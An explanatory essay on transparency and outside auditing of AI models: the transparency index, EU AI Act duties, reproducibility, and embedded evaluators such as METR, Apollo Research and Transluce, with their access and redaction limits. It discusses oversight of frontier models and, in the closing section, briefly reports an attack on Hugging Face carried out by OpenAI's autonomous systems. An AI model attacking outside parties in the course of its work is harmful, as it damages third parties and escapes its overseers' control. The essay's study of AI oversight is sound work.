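The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose about the large models behind products such as chatbots. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as their data sources, energy use and protection for whistleblowers. The average score was about 41, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models after release. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the questions used to test its models, so a reader can't tell whether a model scored well through ability or because it had memorized the answers.

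The fall from 58 probably exaggerates how much companies changed, because the researchers also rewrote many indicators and added companies they had never scored before, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies that prepared their own reports for the index also scored considerably higher than those whose information the researchers had to find themselves, so the scores partly reflect how much effort companies put into reporting.

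A high score also does not mean that a company behaved well. In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, for example, OpenAI earned a point for naming its web crawler and explaining how website owners can opt out. The point was for disclosure, so a company with a much less convenient opt-out could earn it too. IBM's 95 means that outsiders can learn a lot about how IBM built its model, including things they might object to.

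The European Union's AI Act makes some documents compulsory. According to Kelly, providers of high-risk systems must use suitably representative data and check it for bias, write technical documentation that includes test evidence, give users adequate instructions, and monitor the system after selling it. The Act classes the assessment of people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so these duties cover the bank's model if the bank operates in Europe. Documentation duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, began to apply in August 2025. The Act as passed in 2024 said the duties for uses like credit scoring would apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 at the latest.

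A legal duty makes it riskier to write a false document, but it does not give the applicant access to the document, because the technical documentation is mainly for the authorities. The Act also lets providers of credit-scoring systems assess their own compliance without an outside body.

### Results that others can repeat

Readers don't have to take a developer's word for a result they can reproduce. If the loan model's supplier published its data, code and settings, anyone could retrain the model and compare the scores. This would expose invented results and many honest mistakes, but not faults in the records. Anyone who repeated the pneumonia project with the same records would again find that asthma seemed to protect patients.

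Outsiders can rarely repeat the work behind a leading language model. Wan and colleagues found that companies often gave too little detail for others to reproduce even their tests. Many companies release a model's weights, which lets anyone run the finished model but does not show how the company made it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found none came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Fuller disclosure is possible, and Mozilla's chief technology officer praises a Swiss public consortium for releasing its model's weights, data and training code. But a bank cannot publish the borrowers' records it uses to train a model, and few outsiders could afford to retrain the largest models even with full disclosure.

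### What an auditor with access can find

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company invites outside evaluators because some information about its models could help malicious people or competitors if published. The evaluators see this information privately and publish their conclusions, so an audit substitutes for publishing everything. OpenAI says that outside assessors also protect a company against "self-confirmation". For the public, trust based on an audit is trust through an expert, so it depends on the expert's access, skill and independence.

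Testing a model from outside may not be enough to determine what it can do. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced AI models, sent tasks to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before its release and examined the results. The model did too well on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks for METR to put an upper limit on its abilities. METR judged that the model probably could not fully automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that judgement partly on past trends and a small amount of extra information from Anthropic.

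Auditors can also check a developer's reasoning. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of its evidence was a survey of the model's users. METR (2026) objected to the survey's sample size and question wording, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence, such as its own tests. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's report.

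The reviewers had more evidence than ordinary readers did. According to the updated review, METR also drew on evidence from a previous review, including a draft of an internal review, five passages missing from a public report, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

Private access mattered more with the next report, in August. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research a lot, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought that figure was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Anthropic's public statement may have been true, but it left readers more certain than the company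 was.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low. It also concluded that the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

### Who decides what the auditor can publish

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR staff access similar to an employee's. The six-person team has company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that it cannot veto what METR publishes.

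Removing the veto is a real improvement. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms. They saw only Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have stopped them from publishing. It cut nothing, but when a company has a veto, readers can't know whether the reviews they see are typical or just the ones the company allowed.

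Redactions can still leave readers with very little evidence. Three weeks after the announcement, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but METR could disclose this and described the kinds of evidence that were missing.

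A committee of the British House of Commons then wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that it could not provide the unredacted report, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Verification is harder still because METR thought much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might read it differently, but no other outside expert can see it. Redactions were less of a problem in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR had internal access at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

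OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication. The published arrangements for three teams show that the terms vary between assessors.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
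|---|---|---|---|
| Planned length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | A handful of models, selected internal tests and past transcripts |
| Limits on publishing | Narrow redactions | Redactions, and restrictions on using what employees say | Redactions, and no results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

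OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objected that only two of the four teams seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expected to deepen the relationships, and that assessors could ask to speak to more people.

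Conversations with employees matter because they can reveal what documents leave out, such as a worrying test that nobody wrote up. Apollo Research's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), allow Apollo to publish such a remark only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm the remark, Apollo can report that it declined. OpenAI also cannot remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

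Evaluators' right to describe these limits on their access is very useful to readers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency", and Transluce will list what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. If a team reports that it found no deception but could not see the records most likely to show it, readers will know not to be reassured.

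### Independence and continuing oversight

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because a bank supervisor has legal powers, whereas Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared building that hosts some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

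Companies and evaluators have done more to address financial conflicts of interest than those arising from friendship. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no shares in the company they assess, and Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot. METR's published criticisms of Anthropic are some evidence that it can disagree with its hosts, but in both February and August it agreed with the company's main conclusion about catastrophic risk. METR may well have been right, but the public has no independent way to check.

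A single audit cannot cover changes that a developer later makes to a model or its safeguards. Overseers who stay can notice these changes, and those with enough authority can stop a release. OpenAI has a safety committee with this kind of power. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, quotes testimony that the committee twice formally requested delays to models and that its questions caused other delays. This shows that the committee sometimes acts, but few details are public about when or why it did so, and outsiders therefore cannot judge whether it acted every time it should have.

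### Promises that a hospital can check

Kelly's framework for health care makes oversight routine. It sets out promises about reliability, scope and equity, and shift and uncertainty. For each promise, the developer supplies specified evidence, and the hospital's governance staff and clinical safety officer verify it. They also agree on what counts as a breach.

One of Kelly's measures for the reliability promise is the expected calibration error. To compute it, the hospital groups cases with similar predictions, finds the gap between the average prediction and the real rate in each group, and averages the gaps according to the size of the groups:

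calibration error = sum over groups of (share of cases in group) × |predicted rate − real rate|

A bank could use the same measure. For example, 60% of its borrowers might have a predicted default rate of 2% and a real rate of 2.5%, 30% might have a predicted and real rate of 6%, and 10% might have a predicted rate of 15% and a real rate of 20%. The calibration error would be 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.8 percentage points. This looks small, even though the model underestimates the default rate of the riskiest borrowers by 5 percentage points.

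The scope and equity promise requires the developer to state whom the model is for and to report results separately for each relevant group, because overall figures can hide large errors. For example, a fifth of the borrowers with a score of 0.05 might be self-employed and default at a rate of 9%, while the rest default at 4%. The errors cancel out in the average (0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 4 = 5), so the score matches the overall default rate and only separate results would reveal the errors.

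To help keep the shift and uncertainty promise, a model can decline to answer when a case is too unfamiliar. Kelly's example is PrISM, a prototype that helps choose initial mental health treatment. Kelly tested it on the records of 1,068 patients of a Danish internet clinic. PrISM might pass a case to a clinician whenever its uncertainty is higher than for 95% of the validation cases. It would then decline about 5% of ordinary cases, and a rise to 12% would suggest that the patients or the data had changed. When Kelly added errors to the data, PrISM's uncertainty rose while its accuracy stayed about the same, so a rise in uncertainty is a reason to investigate but does not prove that the model is making more mistakes.

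Kelly admits that many of these measures have no accepted threshold, and defines a breach mainly as a significant change from the model's performance when the hospital adopted it. A model that was poor from the start could therefore avoid a breach for years unless somebody first checked that its starting performance was good enough. The contract also does not settle legal liability. PrISM illustrates how the checks would work, but it does not show that hospitals using them have fewer failures.

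### Labels, documents and the people who read them

Few applicants would read an audit report, so a bank might put a certification label on its website instead. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 about these labels. Labels significantly increased people's trust and willingness to use AI, especially when the stakes were high. In the interviews, labels eased worries about privacy and data protection more readily than worries about model performance.

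This shows that labels can persuade people, but that is useful only if it is hard to get a label for a bad system. Suppose half of all loan models are sound, and an auditor labels 90% of the sound ones. If the auditor also labels 60% of the unsound ones, only 60% of labelled models are sound. If the auditor labels 10% of the unsound ones, 90% of labelled models are sound. An applicant who sees the same label in both cases will probably trust it equally. To test whether labels produce warranted trust, researchers would have to vary how strict the auditor is, give people some way of finding this out, and see whether their trust changed.

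Documents may help professionals be more discerning. In a 2021 experiment by Karen Boyd, 23 people with machine learning skills thought aloud as they worked with a dataset that had deliberate ethical problems. The 11 who had a datasheet raised ethical issues earlier and more often than the other 12. Nobody worked with a sound dataset, so the experiment cannot show whether datasheets help people tell good data from bad or just make them more suspicious.

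### Good process and bad models

Careful developers can still build a bad model, as the pneumonia researchers did. Nobody could have learned from better documents how mortgage borrowers would change between 2006 and 2010. If a bank can test a model on its own borrowers, that test is better evidence of accuracy than any datasheet, just as the University of Michigan's own test of the sepsis model was more informative than Epic's figures.

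Some claims about development cannot be checked from a model's outputs. Two loan models might give identical scores even though one supplier had permission to use its records and the other had stolen them, and an applicant could not find out which was which by testing the scores.

Process evidence can also expose selective reporting. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 90%, and its supplier tests it on 20 separate samples of 1,000 records but publishes only the best result. Chance alone would raise the published figure to nearly 92%. A new test would probably correct the number, but only the supplier's records would reveal the other 19 results and show how reliable its next figure is likely to be.

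Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late for some risks from the most advanced models. A model can do harm inside the company before its release, and the danger may depend on whether the company monitors every use of it. Apollo gives the example of an attack that OpenAI's autonomous systems carried out on the AI company Hugging Face. The cause of the attack arose much earlier in development than the final tests.

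These arguments show that process evidence can answer questions that output tests cannot, but not that a good process makes a model behave better. The transparency index is little help in testing whether it does, partly because it measures disclosure and partly because it covers only 13 companies. With a sample that small, a correlation between scores and later failures would have to be about 0.55 or stronger to be statistically significant by the usual standard.

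A better study would need many models and ratings made in advance. An independent panel might rate how carefully developers had built 200 loan models before any bank used them. Two years later, researchers would measure how far each model's predictions were from actual default rates. They would need to compare models that had similar test scores at the start, because ratings that predicted only what the tests already showed would add nothing. Even then, careful teams might build better models because they had more money or experience. Randomly assigning some teams to extra audits would help separate the effect of the process from the quality of the team.

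Auditors need testing as well. Researchers could give several audit teams copies of the same loan model's files, some altered to include a plausible fault, such as borrowers who appear in both the training and test data. If the teams approved the altered copies as often as the sound ones, an applicant could not take their approval as evidence that the developers had avoided that fault.
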